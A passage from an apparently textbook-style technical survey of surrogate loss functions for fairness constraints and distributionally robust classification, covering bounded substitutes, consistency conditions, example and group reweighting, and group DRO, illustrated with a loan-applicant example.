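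*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) plots the true gap and several substitutes for a family of linear classifiers on a two-dimensional toy dataset. Neither the linear substitute nor a piecewise-linear one, $\min(0, f)$, follows the true gap. The paper's own choice, $\tanh(c \max(0, f))$ with a small constant $c$, follows it better. But that function is zero for everyone the model refuses, so its gradient can't directly raise the score of B2 or B3 above the threshold.

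### Bounded substitutes

The equal-means example makes it easy to test other substitutes. The table gives each function's average for each set of scores, (3, −1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, −3).

| Function of the score | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (true rate) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Linear, $f$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid, $\ln(1+e^f)$ | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0 |
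| Hinge, $\max(0, 1+f)$ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid, $\sigma(f)$ | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Steep sigmoid, $\sigma(5f)$ | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.49 |

Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid as substitutes in 2021. The log-sigmoid fails here as completely as the linear function. The hinge gives the right answer here only by chance. If the second group's scores were (1, 1, −1, −1), the hinge would average 1.00 in both groups, but the true rates would be 25% and 50%.

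In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the true gap and its substitute the surrogate-fairness gap, and attribute much of it to people whose scores are far from the threshold. In logistic classifiers trained on Adult and COMPAS, they count 5% to 8% of people as such outliers, nearly all with positive decisions, compared with 0.8% in Bank Marketing. An unbounded substitute gives these few people a large influence on the fairness term and makes that term vary more from sample to sample.

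Their remedy is the steep sigmoid, $\sigma(wf)$ with an adjustable $w$. They compared it with the other substitutes in the table by training linear classifiers on the same three datasets and testing on a quarter of the data. The steep sigmoid gave smaller true gaps than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid functions, with less variation between runs and similar accuracy.

Yao and colleagues also state a bound. If the surrogate gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and every score is far enough from the threshold that $\sigma(w|f|) \ge 1-\gamma$, they put the true gap at no more than $\varepsilon/2 + \gamma$. This is too small. In the last row of the table, $\varepsilon = 0.49$ and $\gamma = 0.007$, which would limit the true gap to 0.25 when it is actually 0.50. A correct version follows from the fact that the sigmoid is at most $\gamma$ too low for each accepted person and at most $\gamma$ too high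 for each refused one:

$$|\text{true gap}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the last row, this gives 0.50. The bound is much less useful when some scores are near the threshold. Applicant B3 has a score of −0.1, so with $w = 5$ the smallest possible $\gamma$ is 0.38, and the true gap could be as large as 0.61 even if the surrogate gap were zero. A larger $w$ shrinks $\gamma$ but brings back the flat gradients of the 0-1 loss.

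Bounded functions therefore replace one weakness with another, because they can understate the gap between groups. If everyone in one group scores 0.1 and the other group's scores are (3, 3, −3, −3), the plain sigmoid averages 0.525 and 0.5, while the true rates of positive predictions are 100% and 50%.

Yao and colleagues also propose multiplying one group's function by a factor that makes the surrogate gap equal the counted gap for the current model, then retraining and repeating. In the log-sigmoid row, the second group's factor would be about 1.5. This method made models trained with unbounded functions fairer, but sometimes made those trained with bounded functions slightly less fair. It also requires counting decisions between rounds, so it no longer relies entirely on a smooth substitute.

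Two other papers keep the smooth substitute but choose it more carefully. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) imposes non-convex substitutes as hard constraints. On the Adult and Law datasets, rescaling these substitutes brought the model's disparity much closer to the limit the researchers set, especially when that limit was tight, and accuracy stayed high. In *SLIDE*, Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) constructed a substitute for which the trained model satisfies the real constraint as the amount of data grows to infinity. A bank with a few thousand records would still have to count its model's decisions to check that the constraint holds.

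### Bounding the true gap

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a theorem rather than a better substitute function. They adapted the calibration bound of Bartlett and colleagues to the gap in positive rates, bounding the gap from above with a convex function and from below with a concave one.

Their bounds depend on $G_{\max}$, the largest gap any classifier could have on the data. The classifier with this gap accepts exactly the people whose features make them at least as likely as average to belong to group A. If $G_{\max}$ is small, a fairness constraint is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a college that considers only whether applicants' grades are high or low. If 51% of the men and 48% of the women have high grades, no admission rule can have a gap above three percentage points.

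For hinge functions, the bounds simplify to

$$G_{\text{low}}(f) + (1 - G_{\max}) \ \le\ \text{true gap}\ \le\ G_{\text{up}}(f) - (1 - G_{\max}),$$

where $G_{\text{up}}$ is the average of $\max(0,1+f)$ over group A plus the average of $\max(0,1-f)$ over group B, minus 1, and $G_{\text{low}}$ is the same expression with $\min(f,1)$ and $\min(-f,1)$.

A regulator would want a limit of equal size in both directions, but the hinge bounds can confirm one only when the data guarantee it anyway. Whatever the scores are, $G_{\text{up}} - G_{\text{low}}$ is at least 2, so the interval is at least $2G_{\max}$ wide, and every classifier's gap already lies between $-G_{\max}$ and $G_{\max}$. On Adult, with sex as the group, $G_{\max}$ is 0.967 and the interval is at least 1.93 wide. The same obstacle made two-sided hinge proxies impossible to satisfy in the proxy-Lagrangian. A one-sided limit is still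 possible, but it risks a large gap in the other direction.

The method did better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. Ordinary classifiers had gaps of 0.32 to 0.45 on Adult and 0.14 to 0.19 on Dutch, a census dataset. Zhang and colleagues used the limits as settings to tune and measured the true gap afterwards. They reached much smaller gaps than with the covariance constraint or a later convex-concave method from Zafar's group.

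### When the smooth penalty gives the right decisions

Song and colleagues fix the weight on the fairness term and ask whether minimising the smooth objective gives the same decisions as minimising the objective made of counts, rather than whether a small surrogate gap means a small true gap.

For demographic parity with equal costs for both kinds of error, the objective made of counts is, up to a constant,

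$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{error rate} + \lambda\,\pi_A(1-\pi_A)\left(p^+(D_A) - p^+(D_B)\right).$$

The bank chooses the weight $\lambda \ge 0$, and no adversary adjusts it. Because the gap is signed, the penalty keeps decreasing past parity. With a large enough $\lambda$, the best model favors group B.

The best decision for each input depends on $\eta(x)$, the probability of a positive label, and on $\bar\eta(x)$, the probability that the person belongs to group A given the features. Accepting someone changes the two parts of the objective in proportion to $\tfrac12 - \eta$ and $\lambda(\bar\eta - \pi_A)$, so the best rule is to accept when

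$$D(x) = \eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda\left(\bar\eta(x) - \pi_A\right)$$

is positive. Song and colleagues call $D$ the fairness-aware discriminant. If the model may use group membership directly, $\bar\eta$ is 1 or 0, and the rule becomes a separate threshold for each group, as in methods that adjust thresholds after training. For equal opportunity, $\bar\eta$ is the group probability among people with positive labels, and the fairness term is multiplied by $\eta(x)$ divided by the overall share of positive labels.

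Now replace the error with cross-entropy and the gap with the covariance. The expected loss for a single input, as a function of its score $t$, is

$$C(t) = \ln(1+e^t) - S\,t, \qquad S = \eta - \lambda(\bar\eta - \pi_A).$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with an adjusted probability $S$ in place of $\eta$. If $S$ is between 0 and 1, the best score $t$ satisfies $\sigma(t) = S$, so $t$ is positive exactly when $S > \tfrac12$, or equivalently when $D > 0$.

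Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A, and one applicant has a 0.7 probability of repaying and a 0.9 probability of belonging to group A. Without a penalty, the bank accepts. At a penalty weight of 0.6, the adjusted probability is 0.7 − 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.46. The best score is then −0.16, so the bank refuses, which is also the right decision under the true objective. The decision changes at a weight of 0.5.

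At a weight of 1.75 the adjusted probability reaches zero. Above that, lowering the score always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum. At a weight of 2, for instance, $S = -0.1$, so a score of −100 gives a loss of about −10 and a score of −1,000 gives a loss of about −100.

### Conditions on the slopes at zero

The match between the two objectives doesn't depend on logistic loss in particular. Write $L_1$ and $L_{-1}$ for the training loss on positive and negative labels, and $\bar L_1$ and $\bar L_{-1}$ for the functions that the fairness term applies to groups A and B. The smooth objective is the average of $L$ minus $\lambda$ times the average of $\bar L$. Song and colleagues define fairness-aware Fisher consistency as the property that, wherever $D \ne 0$, every score with the wrong sign has an expected loss strictly above the minimum. If these functions are convex and differentiable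 at zero and the expected loss is strictly convex, consistency for demographic parity is equivalent to three conditions:

$$\text{(D1)}\quad L_1'(0) < L_{-1}'(0)$$

$$\text{(D2)}\quad L_1'(0) - L_{-1}'(0) = \bar L_1'(0) - \bar L_{-1}'(0)$$

$$\text{(D3)}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_1'(0) + L_{-1}'(0)\right) = \lambda\left(\pi_A \bar L_1'(0) + (1-\pi_A)\bar L_{-1}'(0)\right)$$

Only slopes at zero appear because a convex function slopes down toward its minimum, so the slope of the expected loss at a score of zero determines the decision.

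D1 ensures that a higher probability of repaying pushes the score up. D2 makes the smooth objective trade accuracy against fairness at the same rate as the true one. D3 requires the slope to be zero for someone with $\eta = \tfrac12$ and $\bar\eta = \pi_A$, because accepting and refusing this person are equally good. Together, the three conditions make the slope equal to $(L_1'(0) - L_{-1}'(0))\,D(x)$, which always has the opposite sign to $D$.

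Logistic loss has slopes of $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The covariance term is linear for each group, with slope $\pi_A - 1$ for group A and $\pi_A$ for group B. Both differences in D2 are −1 and both sides of D3 are zero, so the pair is consistent.

Breaking D2 is often harmless. If a programmer accidentally halves the covariance term, the applicant above has an adjusted probability of 0.58 at a weight of 0.6, and the bank wrongly accepts. But accepting is correct at a weight of 0.3, so anyone who tunes the weight will compensate for the mistake without noticing it. Breaking D3 is worse because no choice of weight corrects it. Forgetting to subtract $\pi_A$ in the covariance lowers everyone's adjusted probability by $\lambda\pi_A$, or 0.3 here, which can be corrected by moving the cut-off afterwards.

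### The calibration inequality and the largest weight

Song and colleagues also bound how far a model that hasn't quite reached the minimum can be from the best decisions. Their general inequality has the same form as Bartlett's, with the fairness-aware risks in place of the ordinary ones, and the function on its left-hand side is invertible exactly when the pair of losses is consistent. For logistic loss with the covariance penalty it gives

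$$R_{\text{fair}}(f) - R_{\text{fair}}^* \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{smooth}}(f) - R_{\text{smooth}}^*\right)}.$$

An excess smooth risk of 0.02 thus allows an excess of 0.1 in the true objective. If all of that excess were error, the error rate would be 20 percentage points above the best model's, the same as without a fairness term. But with $\lambda = 0.6$ and groups of equal size, the gap has a coefficient of only 0.15, so the bound allows a gap 67 points larger than the best model's at the same error rate. For hinge loss with a linear penalty, Song and colleagues derive a linear bound for equal opportunity.

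All of this assumes that the smooth objective has a finite minimum, which limits how large the weight can be. For the logistic pair, the adjusted probability $S$ has to stay between 0 and 1 for everyone. As the weight rises, $S$ falls for people who are more likely than average to belong to group A, and reaches 0 at a weight of $\eta/(\bar\eta-\pi_A)$. For people who are less likely than average to belong to it, $S$ rises and reaches 1 at a weight of $(1-\eta)/(\pi_A-\bar\eta)$. The limit, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the lowest of these values over all inputs.

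The most extreme input sets the limit for everyone, so one type of applicant who almost certainly defaults and probably belongs to group A is enough to bring the limit close to zero. This limit exists because cross-entropy grows only linearly for large wrong scores, so a linear penalty can outweigh it. Song and colleagues show that exponential loss, $e^{-yf}$, has no such limit for equal opportunity as long as no label is certain.

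### A simulation and a credit study

Song and colleagues' simulation for demographic parity used two normally distributed features, restricted to a square, and a group probability that depended on both. $\lambda_{\max}$ was 1.18, but it would have been zero without the restriction because some inputs would have had almost certain labels. Over 20 runs with 20,000 examples each, the excess risk was lowest at the reference weight of 0.6 and rose steeply at weights above 1.18.

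The simulation confirms the theory in favorable conditions. The model was a linear function of $\eta(x)$ and $\bar\eta(x)$ themselves, so it could represent the best decision rule exactly. A real bank doesn't know these probabilities, and its scorecard may not be able to represent the rule.

The credit study used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom became seriously delinquent within two years. Song and colleagues wanted the model to catch the same share of actual defaulters among people under 25 as among everyone else. Because a positive decision here means flagging someone as a likely defaulter, this version of equal opportunity doesn't directly protect young people who would repay. The study weighted a missed defaulter four times as heavily as a false alarm.

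Without a penalty, a support vector machine had a gap of 12.7 percentage points between the age groups. A penalty weight of 0.9 reduced the gap to 0.15 points and barely changed the cost-weighted error, which went from 0.0401 to 0.0399. At a weight of 2, the gap was 48.9 points. Logistic regression followed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.5 points at a weight of 0.4.

The true gaps are probably larger than the near-zero ones reported. Song and colleagues picked the best weight from the same cross-validation curve they report. Their proportions also imply only about 217 defaulters under 25, so the sampling error in that group's detection rate is around three points. A reduction from 12.7 points to a few points is credible, but a gap as small as 0.15 points is mostly luck.

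### How the covariance can be both misleading and consistent

The positive theory covers the same penalty that fails in the equal-means example. A population version of the example shows how both can be right. In this version, the eight scores are the true log-odds of repaying, so the probabilities are 0.95, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.27 in the first group and 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05 in the second. The model has access to each person's group.

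Training on cross-entropy alone then reproduces the original scores. Their covariance with group membership is zero, so a covariance constraint has no effect, and the rates stay at 25% and 75%. The constraint fails even though the learner can use any function.

A penalty on the second group's lead does change the scores, and the theorem applies to it, but only for weights up to $\lambda_{\max} = 0.095$. No decision changes until the weight reaches 0.46. For every admissible weight, minimising the smooth objective gives the best decisions for the true objective, but those decisions still have a gap of 50 points. Consistency of the penalised objective at a given weight does not guarantee that the weight produces parity.

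The theorem also lets the learner choose any measurable function. Suppose instead that the bank can change only the cut-off for its original eight applicants. Changing the cut-off subtracts the same number from every score, which leaves the difference in average scores unchanged. The covariance is therefore 0.45 at every cut-off, and the penalty has no gradient. The cut-off depends only on cross-entropy and settles at about −0.49, as before, which leaves a gap of 1/4. A cut-off of −0.75 would remove the gap and one of the errors, but no weight on the covariance would move the cut-off there.

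The weight on a smooth penalty is best treated as a setting to tune. The bank trains a model at each of several weights, counts each model's decisions on held-out data, and keeps the model it prefers. Multipliers that respond to the true rates automate this search.

For some populations, no penalty weight works well. In the example above, with exponential loss, raising the weight past 0.46 would make the first group's rate jump from 25% to 100% and the second group's fall from 75% to 0%. The second group's rate would go from 50 points above the first's to 100 points below it. The bank could give both groups a rate of 50% by choosing at random between the two models, using the one with the higher weight for a third of decisions and the other for the rest.

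## Reweighting single examples: when the true loss changes nothing

The fairness methods so far require group labels, which a bank often doesn't have. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race or sex (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*). One response is to let the adversary raise the weight of any applicants, in the hope that a model that performs well under every reweighting also performs well for whatever groups exist. But giving this adversary the 0-1 loss achieves nothing, because the worst-case error rate then ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate.

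### Limits on the weights

As before, the adversary's weights $r_i$ are non-negative and average 1. An f-divergence limits how unequal they can be:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(r_i) \le \delta,$$

where $h$ is a convex function with $h(1)=0$. (Most papers call this function $f$, which here stands for the score.) The chi-square divergence uses $h(r) = (r-1)^2$, and the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence uses $h(r) = r\ln r$. Both belong, up to scaling, to the Cressie–Read family, which *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) analyses. For a member with index $c > 1$, the limit amounts to a cap on the average of $r_i^c$.

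A simpler rule caps every weight at $1/\alpha$. The adversary then puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, so the worst-case loss is their average loss. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The cap of 2 in the earlier example of the eight loan applicants corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$.

### Why the worst case ranks models by ordinary error

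Hu and colleagues prove the equivalence for any f-divergence. Suppose a model has error rate $e$ and the adversary has picked some weights. Replace the weights on the wrong decisions by their average, and do the same for the right decisions. The weighted error stays the same, and because $h$ is convex, the new weights still respect the limit. The adversary therefore needs only two numbers, $r_1$ for wrong decisions and $r_0$ for right ones, and the worst-case error is

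$$W(e) = \max\{e\,r_1 :\ e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = 1,\ \ e\,h(r_1) + (1-e)\,h(r_0) \le \delta,\ \ r_0, r_1 \ge 0\}.$$

The worst case depends on the model only through its error rate $e$, so two models with the same $e$ have the same worst case, even if they misclassify completely different people.

If $W(e) < 1$, a model with a higher error rate $e' > e$ also has a higher worst case, $W(e') > W(e)$. If $e'$ is at least $W(e)$, any extra weight on the wrong decisions takes the weighted error above $W(e)$. If $e'$ is lower than $W(e)$, the adversary can put the same total weight $W(e)$ on wrong decisions by spreading it over more of them. The weight on each wrong decision and the weight on each right one are then closer to 1, so the adversary can add more weight to the wrong decisions without exceeding the limit. Once $e$ is high enough for the adversary to put all the weight on errors, the worst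 case is 100% and can't rise further.

For the chi-square divergence, solving for the two weights gives $W(e) = e + \sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$ when $e \le 1/(1+\delta)$, and $W(e) = 1$ for larger $e$. For the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that $W(e) = \min(1, e/\alpha)$.

| Ordinary error | Worst 10% of examples | KL, $\delta = 0.5$ | Chi-square, $\delta = 0.5$ |
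|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| 8% | 80% | 45% | 27% |
| 12% | 100% | 53% | 35% |

The values differ a lot between columns, but the order of the settings is the same in each. An engineer who chooses the regularisation strength with the lowest worst-case error on validation data would therefore make the same choice using ordinary error, which doesn't require running an adversary.

The theorem holds for every family of models, on both a finite sample and the whole population. It assumes that each decision is fixed rather than random and that the adversary can weight each example independently. It does not apply if the adversary can only reweight whole groups, because then it matters which groups the errors fall in.

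### Cross-entropy changes the ranking, often for the worse

Cross-entropy takes many values, so the equivalence doesn't apply when both players use it. Suppose two models each classify 100 examples. A confident model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on 95 examples and 0.05 on the other five. A cautious model gives the correct class a probability of 0.85 on 92 examples and 0.4 on the other eight.

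| Model | Error | Worst-10% error | Average cross-entropy | Worst-10% cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Cautious | 8% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Ordinary training selects the confident model, but training on the worst 10% selects the cautious one, even though the cautious model has higher error both on average and in the worst 10%.

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, reweighting the cross-entropy mostly doesn't change the decisions. Hu and colleagues assume that the learner can use any function of the input, the data distribution is known, $h$ is differentiable, and the surrogate is calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically. They show that the minimax solution then makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier for the unweighted data, at least wherever the adversary leaves some weight.

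The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the solution refuses a type of applicant even though most of them repay. A calibrated loss leads to a refusal only if the defaulters of this type outweigh the repayers after reweighting, so each defaulter must have more weight than each repayer. But the model refuses them all, so its loss is higher on the repayers. Moving a little weight from defaulters to repayers would raise the weighted loss, and it would also make the weights more equal, which the limit allows. So the adversary's weights weren't the worst case.

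This argument doesn't cover ties, which a strong adversary can force, as it did with the identical application forms. If all applicants look alike and 60% repay, a KL limit of about 0.02 is enough to force a tie. A bank that refuses ties then refuses everyone, so its error rate is 60% instead of 40%.

Hu and colleagues' result for finite data allows any family of models that gradients can train, including neural networks, but only models with a single score. It says that wherever reweighted training comes to rest, ordinary training on some steeper loss could also come to rest. At the adversary's best reply, an example with a higher loss never needs a lower weight, since swapping the two weights would raise the total. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function $r(\ell)$ of the loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the weighted loss with these weights held fixed,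 so each example affects training as if its loss had the slope

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial f} = r(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}.$$

With a KL limit, $r(\ell)$ is proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on $\delta$ and on the losses. When $\gamma = 1$, the reweighting turns cross-entropy into the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, cross-entropy has a slope of size $1-p$ and the weight is proportional to $1/p$. Their product is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, which is the size of the exponential loss's slope. An example with $p = 0.01$ then has a gradient 99 times as large as one with $p = 0.5$, compared with about twice as large under cross-entropy, so one applicant with a wrongly recorded label can outweigh dozens of others.

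If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper loss is too, provided the adversary gives some weight to examples with a score of zero. The adversary always does this under a limit on KL divergence. Training then still aims for the lowest ordinary error, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues support this. They trained linear models with cross-entropy on eight datasets, with and without a KL adversary at $\delta = 0.5$. The adversary raised the average test error on all eight, from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST and from 25.2% to 30.8% on the satellite-image dataset Satimage. By the equivalence theorem, the worst-case error rose as well, on Satimage from about 73% to 79%. The reweighted models did have the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, so the optimisation worked, but it improved the cross-entropy rather than the error.

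The difficulty is specific to classification. In regression, people usually train on the loss they care about, and Hu and colleagues accept that reweighting can then make a model more robust. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies f-divergence limits to training language models by regression on rewards, where the 0-1 equivalence isn't an obstacle.

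### Spreading the errors by randomising

Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by letting the model randomise. If a fixed model is wrong on 5% of examples, the adversary can include all of them in the worst 10%, so the worst-10% error is 50%. If every example instead has a 5% chance of a wrong decision, reweighting doesn't change the error, and the worst-10% error is 5%. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised model never has a higher worst-share error than a fixed model with the same average error.

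The paper's example has five models, each with 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every example. Any one model has an error of 100% on its worst 10% of examples. Drawing one of the five at random for each decision reduces this to 20%. A majority vote of the five is a fixed rule and does even better here, because it is right every time. The vote is right on any example that fewer than half the models get wrong. Randomising is more useful when the bank can't deploy a vote, or when most of the models are wrong on some examples.

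Randomising can't spread errors that arise because identical inputs have different labels. If all applicants look alike and 95% repay, accepting everyone gives a 50% error rate on the worst 10%. Accepting each applicant with probability 0.9 gives repayers a 10% chance of error and defaulters a 90% chance. The worst 10% is half defaulters and half repayers, so its error rate is still 50%. Zhai and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that each input has only one possible label.

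Their algorithm builds the mixture by boosting, which trains models one after another on reweighted data. After each model, an exponentiated-weight step raises the weight of every example the model got wrong, and the next model trains on minibatches drawn with these weights. Finally, a linear programme chooses the model probabilities that minimise the worst-share error on validation data. This is the mixed arrangement again, because the weights depend on counted errors while each model trains on cross-entropy.

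If each new model has a weighted error of at most $g$, then after enough rounds an equal mixture of the models has a worst-share training error of at most $g + \varepsilon$. The number of rounds needed is proportional to $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this requires at least 500 models. Zhai and colleagues used 50 or 100, each fine-tuned from a common starting model, and found that progress was slow after about 30. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as ordinary training.

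The experiments used COMPAS, CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. For small $\alpha$, the mixture had a much lower worst-share error than a single model, but it was less accurate on the examples that ordinary training handles well. For large $\alpha$, the linear programme put nearly all the probability on the first, ordinary model.

The guarantee applies before the random draw. After the draw, some people have received wrong decisions, and an adversary who could see the draw would find them. This is acceptable if the concern is a future shift in who applies, because the shift doesn't depend on the draw. The guarantee is less reassuring if applicants can try again, as Zhai and colleagues note. Someone who should be refused but has a 20% chance of acceptance on each attempt has an 89% chance of being accepted at least once in ten attempts.

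### Protecting groups that nobody recorded

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses example weights to protect unknown groups. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the adversary can put all the weight on that group without raising any example's weight above $1/\alpha$. The average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples is therefore an upper bound on the group's average loss, and it can be computed without knowing who is in the group.

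For the 0-1 loss, the bound is $e/\alpha$. With an overall error rate of 5%, a group that makes up 10% of applicants has an error rate of at most 50%. The only way to improve this guarantee is to lower the overall error rate.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square limit of $\delta = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 for a group that makes up 10% of the population. With this limit, the worst-case error reaches 100% once the overall error exceeds 1.2%. A limit of $1/\alpha - 1$, or 9, is enough to cover the group, because weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1 have a mean square of at most $1/\alpha$. With this smaller limit, the worst-case error reaches 100% only at an overall error of 10%.

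In practice, their adversary uses the same smooth loss as the learner. For a chi-square limit, it doesn't even have to compute the weights, because training can minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\ \ell_i - b)^2$$

for a threshold $b$ that the engineer tunes. Examples with a loss below $b$ have no effect.

One simulation had two groups of users who left a service in proportion to its error rate for their group. With ordinary logistic regression, users in the smaller group gradually left, and accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining in most runs. The robust version kept accuracy for that group at about 80%. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which concerns the worst reweighting of all examples rather than the error of one particular group. The simulation also used $b = 0.95$, which is above the cross-entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at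 a score of zero. Training therefore ignored every example near the decision boundary, including some that were misclassified. The resulting loss isn't calibrated, so the argument that training still aims at the lowest ordinary error doesn't apply.

The simulated data also suited the method, because a single boundary was accurate for both groups. In a test with people, training tweet autocompletion the same way raised the median satisfaction of minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. But Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people whose examples have high losses may not be those who historically faced discrimination.

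### Adversaries that have to learn the weights

An adversary can also be a model that calculates each example's weight from its features and label. Similar examples then get similar weights, so the adversary can't single out every mistake and the equivalence theorem no longer applies.

Lahoti and colleagues train such an adversary alongside the learner, and both use cross-entropy. On their small datasets, a linear adversary worked best. They rescale its output so that no example's share of the total weight falls below half its normal share. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, rather than cross-entropy or error rates. The lowest AUC of any group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on Adult and from 0.790 to 0.798 on a law-school dataset, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. This doesn't show that worst-group error improved,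 because the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off used to classify examples. An engineer who cares about errors could give this adversary the 0-1 loss without changing anything else.

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a language model as the adversary, which learns to give more probability to texts on which the learner's own loss is high. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) replaces the language model with an ordinary classifier network that outputs weights directly. The weights are normalised within each batch, and a KL penalty keeps them from becoming too unequal. The adversary and the learner again share the training loss.

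The 2022 method uses the 0-1 loss to choose which model to keep. It saves the learner and the adversary after every pass through the data, then evaluates the learners against all the saved adversaries on validation data and looks for the learner with the lowest worst-case loss. Michel and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using the 0-1 loss for this step consistently gave better results. It can help here because the saved adversaries are a short, fixed list and can't adapt to each learner's mistakes. With a fully flexible adversary, the same step would just select the learner with the lowest ordinary error.

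The table gives worst-group error on test data, in percent. The tasks are film reviews with a misleading word added, toxic tweets grouped by label and dialect, the bird photographs, and hair colour in CelebA.

| Training method | Reviews | Tweets | Birds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 80 | 32 | 60 |
| Example weights, chi-square | 95 | 84 | 31 | 58 |
| Example weights, worst share | 76 | 89 | 55 | 64 |
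| Example weights, KL | 72 | 82 | 28 | 57 |
| Learned weights (2022) | 49 | 46 | 27 | 44 |
| Group labels known | 32 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

Reweighting single examples helped a lot on the reviews and otherwise made little difference or did harm. Learned weights clearly did better than this on reviews and tweets, though they raised the average error from 5% to 13% on reviews and from 18% to 23% on tweets. On the birds, their lead over the KL adversary was within the variation between runs. With group labels, the worst-group error on hair colour was a quarter of the error with learned weights, so a bank that can lawfully collect the labels has good reason to do so.

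## Reweighting groups: lowering the worst-group error

A bank that knows each applicant's group can restrict the adversary to one weight per group. The adversary can then no longer single out individual mistakes, so ranking models by worst-case error is no longer the same as ranking them by ordinary error rate. With large neural networks, however, this adversary often cannot raise the training error, because a network that fits all its training data makes no training errors in any group.

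### Why group weights change the ranking

Right and wrong decisions in the same group now share a weight, so the equivalence theorem for single examples no longer applies. For a small enough chi-square limit $\delta$, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case error is

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g s_g\,\big(R_g(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data. The second term grows with the spread of the group error rates.

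Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One model has error rates of 2% and 18%, and another has 12% in both. If the adversary reweights single examples, the first model ranks better because its overall error is 10%, compared with 12% for the second. If the adversary reweights groups, with $\delta = 0.5$, the first model's worst-case error is 15.7% and the second's is 12%, so the second ranks better.

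Hu and colleagues tested group weights on linear classifiers with a KL limit of 0.5. The groups were either the classes themselves or subcategories of them, such as the individual digits when ten digits are merged into two classes. The table gives ordinary test error and worst-case test error under group reweighting, in percent.

| Data and groups | Ordinary training | Example weights | Group weights |
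|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| MNIST, digits | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |

Group weights lowered the worst-case error in 11 of 12 tests, all except Satimage grouped by class. Ordinary error often rose substantially, and on the Letter data it nearly doubled. Both players trained on cross-entropy, and only the evaluation used the 0-1 loss, so these experiments show that using groups helps, but not that a 0-1 adversary does.

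### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues bring group weights to neural networks with an algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It starts with a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}$, where $\eta_q$ is the adversary's step size.
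4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Move the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learner's step size.

Suppose the bank starts with equal group weights, uses $\eta_q = 0.1$ and draws applicant B2, whose cross-entropy is 0.97. Group B's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.524, and the learner takes a step to raise B2's score. If the bank draws A2 instead, group A's weight rises to 0.508, even though the decision on A2 is correct.

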